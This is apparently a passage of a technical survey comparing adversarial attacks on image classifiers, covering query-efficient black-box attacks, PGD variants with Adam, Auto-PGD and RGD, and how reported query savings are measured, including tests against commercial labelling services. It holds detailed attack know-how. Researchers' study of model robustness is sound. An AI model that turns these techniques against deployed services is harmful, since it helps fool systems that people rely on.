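Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a vision transformer. The table shows the mean ℓ2 perturbation for Sign-OPT first and ARS-OPT second. Neither attack used a surrogate model.

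| Target and attack type | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 48.23; 46.60 | 23.27; 24.24 | 8.79; 9.30 | not reported |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 65.20; 65.53 | 48.33; 46.60 | 27.53; 24.02 | 16.28; 12.69 |
| Swin, untargeted | 53.40; 41.91 | 26.41; 20.04 | 9.90; 7.21 | not reported |
| Swin, targeted | 44.91; 38.85 | 35.98; 26.14 | 25.27; 12.99 | 19.95; 6.96 |

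In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards, and its final perturbation was 6 per cent larger. In the other three settings, its final perturbation was smaller than Sign-OPT's, by 22 per cent in targeted attacks on Inception-v4, 27 per cent in untargeted attacks on Swin and 65 per cent in targeted attacks on Swin.

The last of these gains is a very large saving in queries. ARS-OPT reached a mean of 19.70 after 6,000 queries, while Sign-OPT was still at 19.95 after 20,000. However, Sign-OPT was unusually weak in this setting. HopSkipJump, which normally performs about as well as Sign-OPT, had reached 12.75 by then.

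The targeted attacks may also have been easier than usual. The target was always the next class in ImageNet's list, and neighbouring classes, such as two breeds of dog, are often similar.

The researchers also ran untargeted attacks on CLIP, counting an attack as a success if the ℓ2 perturbation was below √(0.001d), or 12.3 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Sign-OPT's success rate rose only from 15.2 per cent at 2,000 queries to 19.4 per cent at 10,000, while ARS-OPT's rose from 16.2 to 30.7 per cent. ARS-OPT's advantage in this test appeared gradually, as one would expect if it came from accumulated momentum.

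The advantage appeared much sooner on Swin, where ARS-OPT's mean perturbation in untargeted attacks was already 22 per cent smaller after 2,000 queries. If each estimate took 200 queries, as in Sign-OPT, the attacker had made fewer than ten updates by then, so momentum had little time to build up.

Other differences between the attacks could explain such an early lead. Sign-OPT adds up signed directions and chooses the step size by line search. ARS-OPT measures the slope along the combined direction, then takes a step whose size depends on that slope and on a fixed L̂. Xu and colleagues credit the look-ahead direction with keeping the targeted attacks out of local minima. ARS-OPT's step rule may also help, because it still moves the search where a line search might find no improvement and leave it in place.

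A run with α set to zero would separate these explanations. The attacker would estimate the gradient at the current direction and ignore the momentum direction, with everything else unchanged. The published comparisons do not include such a run, so the differences between ARS-OPT and Sign-OPT reflect the whole new update, not momentum alone.

### Momentum, surrogates and a smaller search space

The next table compares the new update with and without surrogates, and with random directions from a smaller space of 3 × 56 × 56, or 9,408, dimensions. The figures are mean ℓ2 perturbations after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. For Inception-v4, the tests used Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, then added Xception. For Swin, they used ResNet-50, then added ConViT.

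| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 4.03 | 19.80 | 9.62 | 19.45 |
| PARS-OPT, one surrogate | 3.82 | 13.67 | 5.01 | 7.29 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
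| ARS-OPT, smaller space | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, one surrogate, smaller space | 3.54 | 7.84 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates, smaller space | 3.45 | 8.33 | 3.85 | 4.80 |

Comparing Prior-OPT with PARS-OPT is the fairest test of the new update, because both use the same surrogates and the same method for the biased estimate. The results follow a similar pattern to those for Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT. On Inception-v4, the new update reduced the perturbation by only 2 to 5 per cent in untargeted attacks, but by about 31 per cent in targeted attacks. On Swin, the reduction was 34 to 48 per cent in untargeted attacks and 62 per cent in targeted attacks. The gain therefore does not depend on Sign-OPT's particular estimate, though it may still come partly from the fixed step.

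On CLIP, the new update raised the success rate at 10,000 queries from 51.4 to 65.8 per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 73.4 to 78.8 per cent with ConViT added. With both surrogates, PARS-OPT was slightly behind Prior-OPT at 2,000 and 4,000 queries. The update seems to help less when the estimate is better, at least early in the attack.

Surrogates help mostly in untargeted attacks. Adding two of them to ARS-OPT cut the final perturbation by 67 per cent on Inception-v4 and 55 per cent on Swin. In targeted attacks, they helped early but hardly changed the final result. On Inception-v4, they lowered the mean perturbation from 65.53 to 43.91 after 2,000 queries, but only from 12.69 to 12.32 after 20,000. With just one surrogate, PARS-OPT ended slightly behind ARS-OPT on both models.

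The smaller space reduced ARS-OPT's perturbation by 42 to 58 per cent across all four settings. If the true gradient lay entirely within this space, 200 sign tests on Inception-v4 would give a cosine of 0.117 instead of 0.022. Only part of the gradient lies there, so the actual gain in accuracy is smaller. The restriction also lowers k to about 74, so the accelerated bound would overtake the plain one sooner, at about 15,000 queries.

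Restricting the space and adding surrogates do not combine well. In targeted attacks from the smaller space, each extra surrogate made the final perturbation larger. In untargeted attacks, two surrogates also did better with the full space than with the smaller one. The best choices in these tests were PARS-OPT with two surrogates for untargeted attacks, and ARS-OPT with the smaller space and no surrogates for targeted ones.

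Sign-OPT was not run in the smaller space, so the tests cannot show how much momentum adds there. Restricting the search also works well without ARS-OPT's update. QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that also searches a smaller space, reduced HopSkipJump's perturbation by 30 to 69 per cent across the same four settings. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, QEBA finished with a perturbation of 3.66, against 3.92 for ARS-OPT in its smaller space. QEBA was much further ahead after 2,000 queries, with 16.54 against 25.02. On Swin, ARS-OPT finished well ahead, with 3.99 against QEBA's 7.02.

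The paper's claim to surpass 13 earlier attacks holds for the best variant in each setting, not for momentum alone. In untargeted tests on Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT with neither surrogates nor a smaller space did worse than seven of those attacks, namely Sign-OPT and six that used surrogates or a smaller space.

### Adam with labels only

A brief search found no published test of Adam itself in a hard-label attack. The closest is an experiment in the Sign-OPT paper, in which Cheng and colleagues minimised g(θ) with ZO-SignSGD, a score-based method that keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the estimated gradient. It was inefficient when every boundary distance was measured by binary search. Replacing those searches with one-query sign tests made it much better, but Sign-OPT still converged faster. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Sign-OPT keeping the sizes of the coordinates,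 which ZO-SignSGD discards.

Adam would probably gain little from scaling each coordinate separately, for the same reason as in ZO-AdaMM. With 200 sign tests on an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, about 99.9 per cent of the estimate's squared length is noise.

Adam also adapts its steps to the overall size of the gradient, but a plain sum of signed directions has about the same length whether the gradient is steep or shallow. An attacker could multiply the sum by a measured slope, as in ARS-OPT, and give the result to Adam. Adam would then divide by its averages, which would cancel much of the slope information that the attacker had used queries to measure. Momentum is therefore the part of Adam most likely to help, and an attacker can add it to Sign-OPT without the rest.

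## Adam against sign steps when gradients are exact

The value of Adam and momentum is easier to judge in a white-box attack because the gradients have no estimation noise. Researchers measure the computation in gradient evaluations instead of queries, and each evaluation takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. They use white-box attacks mainly to test defended models, and a thorough test can take thousands of evaluations per image.

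Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, ordinary PGD updates the image by

x_{t+1} = P(x_t + α sign(g_t))

where g_t is the gradient of the loss, α is the step size and P clips each pixel value to within ε of its clean value. The version with Adam replaces the sign with Adam's ratio of running averages:

x_{t+1} = P(x_t + α m̂_t / √v̂_t)

Adam and sign steps both use one gradient evaluation per update, so Adam saves computation only if it fools the model in fewer updates or fewer restarts. The first step is the same under both, because each of Adam's averages then contains a single gradient. Later steps differ mainly at pixel values whose gradient keeps changing sign, where only Adam shortens its steps.

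### Two opposite findings

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) used Adam to test a new defence that trains a model so that its loss changes almost linearly around each image. They report that Adam consistently gave a stronger attack than steps using the sign of the gradient.

Each of the Adam attacks ran for 200 steps from each of 20 random starts and counted as successful if any run fooled the model. The strongest attack, which targeted every wrong class, kept the step size at 0.1. The untargeted attack cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 steps and to 0.001 after 150.

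However, Qin and colleagues give no figures comparing the two rules under equal conditions. The only sign-step attack in their tables ran for 20 steps of ε/10. Across 12 CIFAR-10 models, the untargeted Adam attack lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points more than this sign-step attack, but each Adam run was also ten times as long.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares Adam with sign steps on three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models, all adversarially trained. Every attack had 100 steps. The table shows each model's accuracy under attack in per cent, first with Adam and then with sign steps. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

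| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | Probability margin | Alternating losses | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, first version (CIFAR-10) | 72.26; 70.65 | 69.65; 68.62 | 69.52; 68.47 | 68.83; 67.88 | 71.90; 67.72 |
| WideResNet-28, second version (CIFAR-10) | 71.72; 70.31 | 69.22; 68.22 | 69.19; 68.10 | 68.42; 67.46 | 71.46; 67.33 |
| RWRN-70 (CIFAR-10) | 75.14; 73.98 | 73.09; 71.94 | 73.03; 71.16 | 72.25; 71.15 | 74.90; 71.10 |
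| ViT-B (ImageNet) | 57.39; 55.34 | 55.93; 55.01 | 54.72; 53.61 | 54.21; 53.00 | 55.10; 52.82 |
| Swin-B (ImageNet) | 58.50; 57.26 | 56.92; 56.28 | 55.98; 54.93 | 55.27; 54.55 | 61.04; 54.57 |
| ConvNeXt-S (ImageNet) | 53.58; 52.69 | 52.63; 51.94 | 51.50; 50.38 | 50.79; 49.93 | 52.97; 49.74 |

The columns differ in the loss the attacker tries to increase. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. The margin, also used in Prior-OPT, compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the other classes. The probability margin does the same with probabilities. PMA is Xie and colleagues' own attack, which uses the probability margin in two stages.

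They conclude that Adam does not significantly improve the attack, but in their figures Adam was weaker than sign steps in all 48 comparisons, by 0.64 to 6.47 points. These comparisons cover all eight attacks they tested, including three not shown here. Two of the sign-step figures differ by up to 0.6 points from those elsewhere in the paper, but not by enough to change which rule did better.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

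The two Adam attacks move at very different speeds. Qin and colleagues use a step size of 0.1, more than three times the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). Their first step therefore takes almost every pixel value to one end of its allowed range, and a later step can cross the whole range.

Xie and colleagues changed more than the optimiser. They wrote the perturbation of each pixel value as ε tanh(w) and used Adam to adjust w, with an initial step size of 0.05. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation can never exceed the limit ε, but it approaches that limit slowly. Even if the gradient never changes sign, w moves by only about 0.05 per step, so a value that starts at the clean image takes about 30 steps to reach 90 per cent of the limit. Reaching the same distance in the opposite direction would then take about 60 more, which leaves little time to correct mistakes within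 100 steps.

This slowness may also explain why Adam did worst in PMA and in Margin Decomposition, the older attack that PMA builds on. Adam was 2.1 to 6.5 points weaker in these two and 0.6 to 2.5 points weaker in the other six. Both attacks use only one part of the loss for the first 25 steps and the full loss after that. By step 25, a pixel value that has moved steadily under Adam is at 85 per cent of the limit, and reversing it takes 50 of the remaining 75 steps. The sign-step version of PMA starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole range in one step.

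The loss function alone does not explain the disagreement, because Xie and colleagues found Adam 0.6 to 1.2 points weaker even with the margin loss that Qin and colleagues used. The loss mattered more than the optimiser, though. With sign steps, switching from cross-entropy to alternating losses lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points on all six models. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) had proposed this alternation in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* and reported that it beat single-loss PGD on all 25 models they tested.

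The step schedule could account for part of Adam's advantage in the earlier paper. Qin and colleagues found that reducing the step size especially helped on models with obfuscated gradients, where the loss surface is so jagged that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. An attacker can reduce sign steps in the same way, but Qin and colleagues do not say whether their sign-step attacks did so.

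Restarts may have added less than their number suggests. When Xie and colleagues split PMA's 100 steps into five runs of 20, the attack became weaker, with accuracy under attack rising by 0.2 to 0.5 points on six models. Restarts can therefore be a poor use of a small budget, though they may still help when each has 200 steps, as in Qin and colleagues' attack.

A fair test would apply both rules directly to the pixel values, with the same loss and number of evaluations, and tune the step size and schedule separately for each. Neither paper reports one. The slow tanh version is a good reason not to draw a general conclusion about Adam from the 2024 result, and no published comparison supports the 2019 claim.

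### Why sign steps suit an ℓ∞ limit

If the loss were linear within the allowed range, the best perturbation would move each pixel value to its limit in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, regardless of the gradient's size. Suppose an image has two pixel values with gradients of 4 and 1, and each may change by up to 1. Changing both by 1 raises the loss by 5. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest change is 1, changes them by 1 and 0.25 and raises the loss by 4.25.

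Like the sign step, Adam mostly removes differences in gradient size between pixel values, so it adds little under an ℓ∞ limit. Its scaling of each pixel value is far more accurate with exact gradients than with estimates, but this scaling helps the attack less.

Real losses are not linear, so the attacker has to take several steps. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared sign steps, raw gradient steps and the paper's own method, raw gradient descent (RGD), on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255. Each cell shows the model's accuracy, then the share of pixel values that had reached the limit.

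| Steps | Sign steps | Raw gradient steps | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5%; 31.7% | 58.7%; 24.2% | 55.7%; 34.5% |
| 3 | 46.7%; 74.5% | 46.7%; 47.8% | 45.1%; 60.1% |
| 5 | 43.8%; 83.2% | 45.0%; 55.3% | 43.4%; 67.0% |
| 7 | 43.2%; 86.9% | 44.5%; 59.1% | 42.9%; 70.6% |

The sign-step attack was behind after one step, probably because it started from random noise while the other two started from the clean image. By the fifth step it had overtaken the attack that used raw gradient steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sign steps making larger changes, which bring more pixel values to the limit.

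They support this with a theorem for a small network with one hidden layer. The theorem gives an upper bound on how much the loss can rise in one step. The bound grows with the change in the perturbation, so a larger change allows a larger rise but does not guarantee one. The table also shows that having more pixel values at the limit does not always make an attack stronger. RGD produced the lowest accuracy after seven steps, although it had fewer pixel values at the limit than sign steps did.

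### Keeping what clipping discards

Yang and colleagues argue that raw gradient steps fail mainly because PGD clips the perturbation after every update. If a strong gradient pushes a pixel value far past the limit, clipping brings it back to the limit and discards the information that the gradient was strong.

RGD keeps an unclipped perturbation δ and updates it by

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + α g_t

The attacker adds a clipped copy of δ_t to the image and computes g_t at that point, so the model only receives allowed perturbations. The final adversarial example also uses the clipped copy.

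Suppose the limit and step size are both 1, and one pixel value receives gradients of 5, −1 and −1. If the attacker clips after each raw step, the perturbation goes to 1, then 0, then −1. In RGD, the unclipped perturbation δ goes to 5, then 4, then 3, so the clipped value stays at 1. Because δ sums all past gradients with equal weight, RGD behaves like momentum without decay. This helps when the early gradients were right but slows correction when they were wrong.

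With seven steps, RGD was stronger than sign-step PGD in 17 of 19 combinations of model, dataset and limit, and tied in the other two. The gains were small, at 0.03 to 1.15 points. Raw steps with ordinary clipping were weaker than sign steps in 15 combinations, by as much as 4.9 points, so RGD's gains came mostly from removing the clipping.

RGD needs no extra gradient evaluations during the attack, but its step size is harder to choose. Raw gradients are tiny and vary between models, so Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 1 to at least 30,000, compared with 0.2ε to 2ε for sign steps. An attacker who has to repeat the wider search for each model could easily use more evaluations for tuning than the method saves.

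RGD's lead also shrank as the number of steps increased from 5 to 20. It is therefore most useful when the attacker can run only a few steps, as in adversarial training, where every training image needs an attack. A WideResNet trained with five-step RGD kept 52.2 per cent accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 37.9 per cent for one trained with five-step PGD. With ten-step training, the figures were 52.2 and 48.3 per cent. A stronger test attack might give lower figures for both methods.

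### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, kept the sign step but added momentum and an automatic step size. In their method, Auto-PGD, the attacker first computes the image z that an ordinary sign step would give, then combines this move with the previous one:

x_{t+1} = P(x_t + 0.75 (z − x_t) + 0.25 (x_t − x_{t−1}))

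If the last update raised a pixel value by 4/255 and the new sign step would lower it by 4/255, the value falls by only 2/255. If both moves are in the same direction, the value changes by the full 4/255. Like Adam, this rule takes shorter steps where the gradient keeps changing sign.

The step size starts at 2ε, and the attacker considers halving it at fixed checkpoints. With a budget of 100 iterations, these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attacker halves the step size if either condition holds:

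- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was the same at both.

Each time Auto-PGD halves its step size, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The long early steps thus explore the allowed range, and the shorter later ones refine the best result. Adam adjusts the step separately for each pixel value, whereas Auto-PGD sets one step size for the whole image, based on whether the loss is rising.

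Auto-PGD's checkpoints are set as fractions of the iteration budget, so the attack behaves differently when it has more iterations. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes after 220. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD that used the same momentum and one of seven fixed step sizes. They tested budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations on two MNIST models and two CIFAR-10 models. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every budget, and almost always reduced the models' accuracy further. The fixed-step attacks soon levelled off at worse values, so most of their later gradient evaluations achieved little. With a larger budget, Auto-PGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

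In a wider test on 43 models with 100 iterations, they compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum. The table shows how often Auto-PGD beat the best of the six. It also compares the models' average accuracy under Auto-PGD with their average accuracy under the fixed-step version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. DLR is a margin loss that does not change when all the model's scores are multiplied by the same number.

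| Loss | Auto-PGD stronger than all six | Best fixed-step version, mean accuracy | Auto-PGD, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 models | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 models | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 models | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The fixed-step version already had momentum, so the gain of 0.8 to 1.9 points comes from the automatic step size and from returning to the best image. Momentum alone helped on the MNIST models but made little difference on the CIFAR-10 models.

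Again, the loss mattered more, with the switch from cross-entropy to DLR lowering Auto-PGD's average by 5.5 points. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and neither a sign step nor Adam can use it. On one model, Croce and Hein made PGD far more effective by dividing the model's scores by a constant before computing the loss.

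They also attacked a CIFAR-10 model that Qin and colleagues had trained and tested with Adam. Qin and colleagues had reported 52.81 per cent accuracy after up to 180 runs of 200 steps per image, or at most 36,000 gradient evaluations. Auto-PGD reached 52.85 per cent with 900 evaluations, a fortieth of that maximum, by aiming at nine wrong classes for 100 steps each. The difference in accuracy is about four of the 10,000 test images. Sign steps can therefore match the Adam attack on this model, but this does not prove that Adam is slower, because Qin and colleagues may not have needed most of their runs.

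Later improvements to Auto-PGD also kept the basic sign step. Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of its 100 updates with RGD, which lowered the accuracy of ten of eleven models by a further 0.05 to 0.33 points. The PMA attack combines sign steps with a better loss and a smoothly falling step size. On 29 models, its 100 steps came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of Auto-PGD with two other attacks. On one of these models, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

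The choice of optimiser can still matter. Antoniou and colleagues note that Auto Conjugate Gradient, which adjusts each update using gradients from earlier steps, outperformed Auto-PGD on a large set of defended models. It is another way to use past gradients without Adam's scaling.

### Stopping when PGD repeats itself

An attacker can also save evaluations without changing the optimiser, by stopping once PGD begins to cycle. If PGD starts at the clean image with a limit of 8/255 and a fixed sign step of 2/255, each pixel's offset from its original value can take at most nine values, from −8/255 to +8/255. If the loss is fixed and the model is deterministic, the next image depends only on the current one, so once an image recurs, the attack repeats the same sequence for ever.

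In the simplest cycle, the attack alternates between two images. Most pixel values stay at their limits, while a few step up and down because their gradients change sign each time. If the cycle begins at step 40 of 100, the attacker can detect it at step 42 and stop with the same result as the full run. The attacker can then save the remaining 58 evaluations or use them for a new start.

The saving comes only on images where the attack fails, because the attacker can stop after a success anyway. On strongly defended models, the attack often fails on half of the images or more.

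Cycle detection works less well with other update rules. With momentum, two consecutive images have to repeat, because the next update depends on both. With Adam, the running averages would have to repeat as well, which is unlikely. Auto-PGD makes long cycles less likely because its second halving condition shortens the step when the best loss stops improving.

### Adaptive optimisers in transfer attacks

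Researchers have also used adaptive optimisers in transfer attacks, in which PGD runs on a surrogate. An early version from 2018 added momentum to the sign step. Later versions use Adam or one of its variants. Nadam adds a look-ahead like the one in ARS-OPT. AdaBelief divides by how much each gradient differs from its running average, rather than by the gradient's size, so it takes long steps where the gradient is steady.

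These attacks are designed to find perturbations that depend less on the peculiarities of one surrogate and so are more likely to fool other models. A higher transfer rate may give a query-based attack a better starting point, but it is not evidence that the optimiser reaches a successful perturbation in fewer steps.

RGD fooled the surrogate slightly less often than sign-step PGD, but its examples transferred better to other models. In ten-step attacks on ImageNet images with a limit of 8/255, RGD fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with almost 100 per cent for PGD. Its examples fooled both VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 59.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 and 54.5 per cent for PGD. On three adversarially trained targets, the gain was less than 1 percentage point.

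## How far the reported savings hold

Copy-and-paste's headline saving is 81 per cent, and R-AdaZO's 5.4-fold speed-up over ZO-AdaMM works out to about the same percentage. But copy-and-paste's figure is for median queries over 1,000 ImageNet images, while R-AdaZO's is for mean iterations on one MNIST digit, so neither figure indicates how well the method would do in the other test.

### Savings that cannot be ranked

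The next table lists five headline savings and the conditions behind them. The copy-and-paste attack is targeted, R-AdaZO's attack was run on a single digit, and the others are untargeted.

| Method | Saving | Compared with | Attacker sees | Size limit | Target | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-and-paste | 81% of median queries | Biased Boundary Attack from the closest photograph | Labels | ℓ2, 25.89 | Inception-v3 | 1,000 |
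| ADBA | 38% of mean queries | RayS | Labels | ℓ∞, 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 1,000 |
| DPAttack | 62% of median queries | ADBA | Labels | ℓ∞, 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 200 |
| RIBA | 25% of median queries | Square Attack | Scores | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9,498 |
| R-AdaZO | 81% of mean iterations | ZO-AdaMM | Scores | ℓ∞, 0.2 | MNIST model | 1 |

The measured saving can vary between papers even for the same pair of attacks. ADBA's mean query count was 38 per cent lower than RayS's in Wang and colleagues' paper, but 52 per cent lower in Liu and colleagues' tests. Both papers used ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, but they differed in the query budget, the number of images and perhaps the trained version of the model.

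A percentage also doesn't show how many queries an attack saves. DPAttack's 62 per cent reduction lowers the median from 102 queries to 39, a saving of 63, while copy-and-paste's 81 per cent reduction saves 4,457. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, the attacker saves 15 cents per image with DPAttack and almost 11 dollars with copy-and-paste.

The target model affects how long an advantage lasts. Liu and colleagues also attacked CLIP on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings. With 50 queries, DPAttack led ADBA by 32 percentage points, about the same as on ResNet-50. With 1,000 queries, it still led by 17.5 points on CLIP, compared with 4 on ResNet-50.

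Some papers report the size of the perturbation rather than the number of queries saved. Xu and colleagues give the mean perturbation at fixed query budgets, and converting this into a saving in queries requires results at several budgets. In untargeted attacks on Swin, ARS-OPT's final perturbation was 27 per cent smaller than Sign-OPT's. By interpolation between the published budgets, ARS-OPT matched Sign-OPT's final result after about 7,600 of the 10,000 queries, a saving of 24 per cent. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4 with two surrogates, PARS-OPT's final perturbation was 31 per cent smaller than Prior-OPT's, but PARS-OPT matched Prior-OPT's final result after only about 9,300 of the 20,000 queries, a saving of 54 per cent. Similar reductions in perturbation can therefore correspond to very different savings in queries.

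Counting iterations or batches causes a similar problem. For example, batching in RIBA reduces the number of rounds but can increase the number of queries.

### What an average over successes leaves out

Most papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only. An attack that succeeds only on a few easy images can therefore look very efficient.

Liu and colleagues report their results this way. The table shows their figures for ResNet-50 with a budget of 1,000 queries. The last column is recalculated from their success rates and means and does not appear in their paper. It assumes that each failed attack used all 1,000 queries. TtBA is a boundary attack from 2025.

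| Attack | Success rate | Median, successes only | Mean, successes only | Mean, failures charged 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce, targeted start | 22.0% | 8 | 184 | 820 |
| Bounce, random start | 18.5% | 149 | 110 | 835 |
| HopSkipJump | 20.5% | 150 | 164 | 829 |
| TtBA | 32.5% | 404 | 414 | 810 |
| RayS | 89.5% | 226 | 312 | 384 |
| ADBA | 93.5% | 97 | 163 | 217 |
| DPAttack, fixed block width | 95.5% | 44 | 127 | 166 |
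| DPAttack, width chosen per image | 97.5% | 36 | 131 | 153 |

Bounce has the lowest median and mean query counts over successes, but it fails on about four-fifths of the images. When failures are included, it needs more than five times as many queries as DPAttack. Of the two versions of DPAttack, the one that chooses the width for each image has the higher mean over successes but the lower mean over all images.

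Bounce's median of 8 queries is also unstable. With a budget of 3,000 queries and a targeted start, it succeeded on only two more images, for a success rate of 23.0 per cent, but its median was 139. Nearly half of its successes come within about ten queries and most of the others take far longer, so one or two images can move the median from one group to the other.

The recalculated means are lower limits, because an attack that fails after 1,000 queries would need more than 1,000 to succeed. RayS, ADBA and both versions of DPAttack had no failures with a budget of 5,000 queries, so their means at that budget needed no adjustment. Those means were about 15 to 36 per cent higher than the ones in the last column.

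The number of queries counted for each failure matters most for attacks that often fail. When each failure counts as 1,000 queries, TtBA and HopSkipJump look about equally good. At the larger budget, where each failure counts as 5,000, TtBA's mean is about 2,600 queries and HopSkipJump's is about 4,000, because TtBA succeeds on more images as the budget grows and HopSkipJump does not.

Taking the median over all images avoids having to choose a query count for failures, provided that the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. ADBA had succeeded on 49.5 per cent of images with 100 queries, so its overall median is about 100. DPAttack passed 50 per cent between 20 and 50 queries. The overall medians for Bounce, HopSkipJump and TtBA are more than 1,000.

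Leaving out failures can also distort comparisons between target models. In the tests by Krone and colleagues, SimBA failed more often on the vision transformer than on Inception-v3, but its successful attacks needed fewer queries on the transformer, with a mean of 1,154 compared with 1,567. Counting only the successes therefore makes the transformer look easier to fool. If each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries, the means are about 2,890 for the transformer and 2,850 for Inception-v3.

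### Adversarially trained models

Liu and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained WideResNets with a budget of 1,000 queries. The rows that include failed attacks in the query count are again recalculated from their figures.

| Measure | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed width | DPAttack, width per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, success rate | 44.5% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| ImageNet, median, successes only | 91 | 58 | 73 | 90 |
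| ImageNet, mean, failures charged 1,000 | 639 | 614 | 567 | 608 |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 20.5% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| CIFAR-10, median, successes only | 222 | 101 | 143 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10, mean, failures charged 1,000 | 854 | 842 | 828 | 833 |

DPAttack's success rate is 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points higher than ADBA's on ImageNet and 1 to 2.5 points higher on CIFAR-10. On the undefended ResNet-50, its lead at 50 queries is 29 to 32.5 points.

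The query budgets also differ, so adversarial training is not the only reason for this gap. At 1,000 queries, DPAttack led ADBA by only 2 to 4 percentage points on the undefended model as well. But ADBA had failed on 6.5 per cent of the images there, and DPAttack reduced that failure rate by between a third and three-fifths. On the defended ImageNet model, ADBA failed on 55 per cent of images, and DPAttack reduced that rate by at most a tenth. When failed attacks are included, DPAttack's mean query count is 24 to 30 per cent below ADBA's on the undefended model, but only 1 to 8 per cent below it on the defended ones.

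More queries might not help much either. In the tests that separated DPAttack's start from its search, ADBA's method succeeded on 45.0 per cent of images on the adversarially trained WideResNet-50 after 500 queries, and on the same percentage after 1,000. For most of the remaining images, these searches probably cannot find an adversarial example within the size limit, so saving queries makes little difference.

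On the defended ImageNet model, DPAttack's successful attacks had a higher median query count than ADBA's. Part of the reason may be that DPAttack uses about 25 queries per image to test several block widths on defended models, compared with 15 on ordinary ones. DPAttack also succeeds on a few additional difficult images, but 11 extra images would move the median up only about six places in the ordered list of query counts.

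These results also count against Liu and colleagues' explanation of why their starting point helps, which relies on a correlation between a model's sensitivity and the image's own frequencies. In the brightness channel, this correlation was far higher for the adversarially trained WideResNet (0.70) than for ResNet-50, yet the starting point helped far more on ResNet-50.

A lead of 5.5 points is 11 of the 200 images. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if only DPAttack succeeded on those 11 and the two attacks had the same result on all the others, but it could easily explain the lead if only DPAttack succeeded on 31 images and only ADBA on 20. In the paper's ResNet-50 results, RayS, which makes no random choices, succeeded on 51 per cent of images with a budget of 200 queries, but with a budget of 1,000, only about 45 per cent had succeeded by query 226. The runs at different budgets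 probably used different images, so the choice of images alone can change the success rate by about 6 points.

Other attacks have been tested even less thoroughly on defended models. RIBA's median of 414 queries on an adversarially trained network comes from 18 successes in 100 attempts. If each failure counted as 10,000 queries, its mean would be about 8,400. Xu and colleagues report that their momentum attacks did best against defended ImageNet models, but PARS-OPT used an adversarially trained surrogate, which a real attacker may not have.

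### Commercial image services

Liu and colleagues also tested DPAttack and ADBA on four commercial image-labelling services. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, ADBA's success rate averaged 58.5 per cent across the four, while the two versions of DPAttack averaged 84 and 91 per cent. With a limit of 0.1, the averages were 76 per cent for ADBA and 98 and 99 per cent for DPAttack.

At the smaller limit, DPAttack's successful attacks needed a mean of about 20 queries and ADBA's about 46. The two attacks succeeded on different shares of the images, so these means, like those for ResNet-50, are not directly comparable. The low counts also suggest that the tests stopped early, when a better starting point helps most. The tests were too expensive to include any other attack, so the results do not show how DPAttack compares with a surrogate-based attack on a real service.

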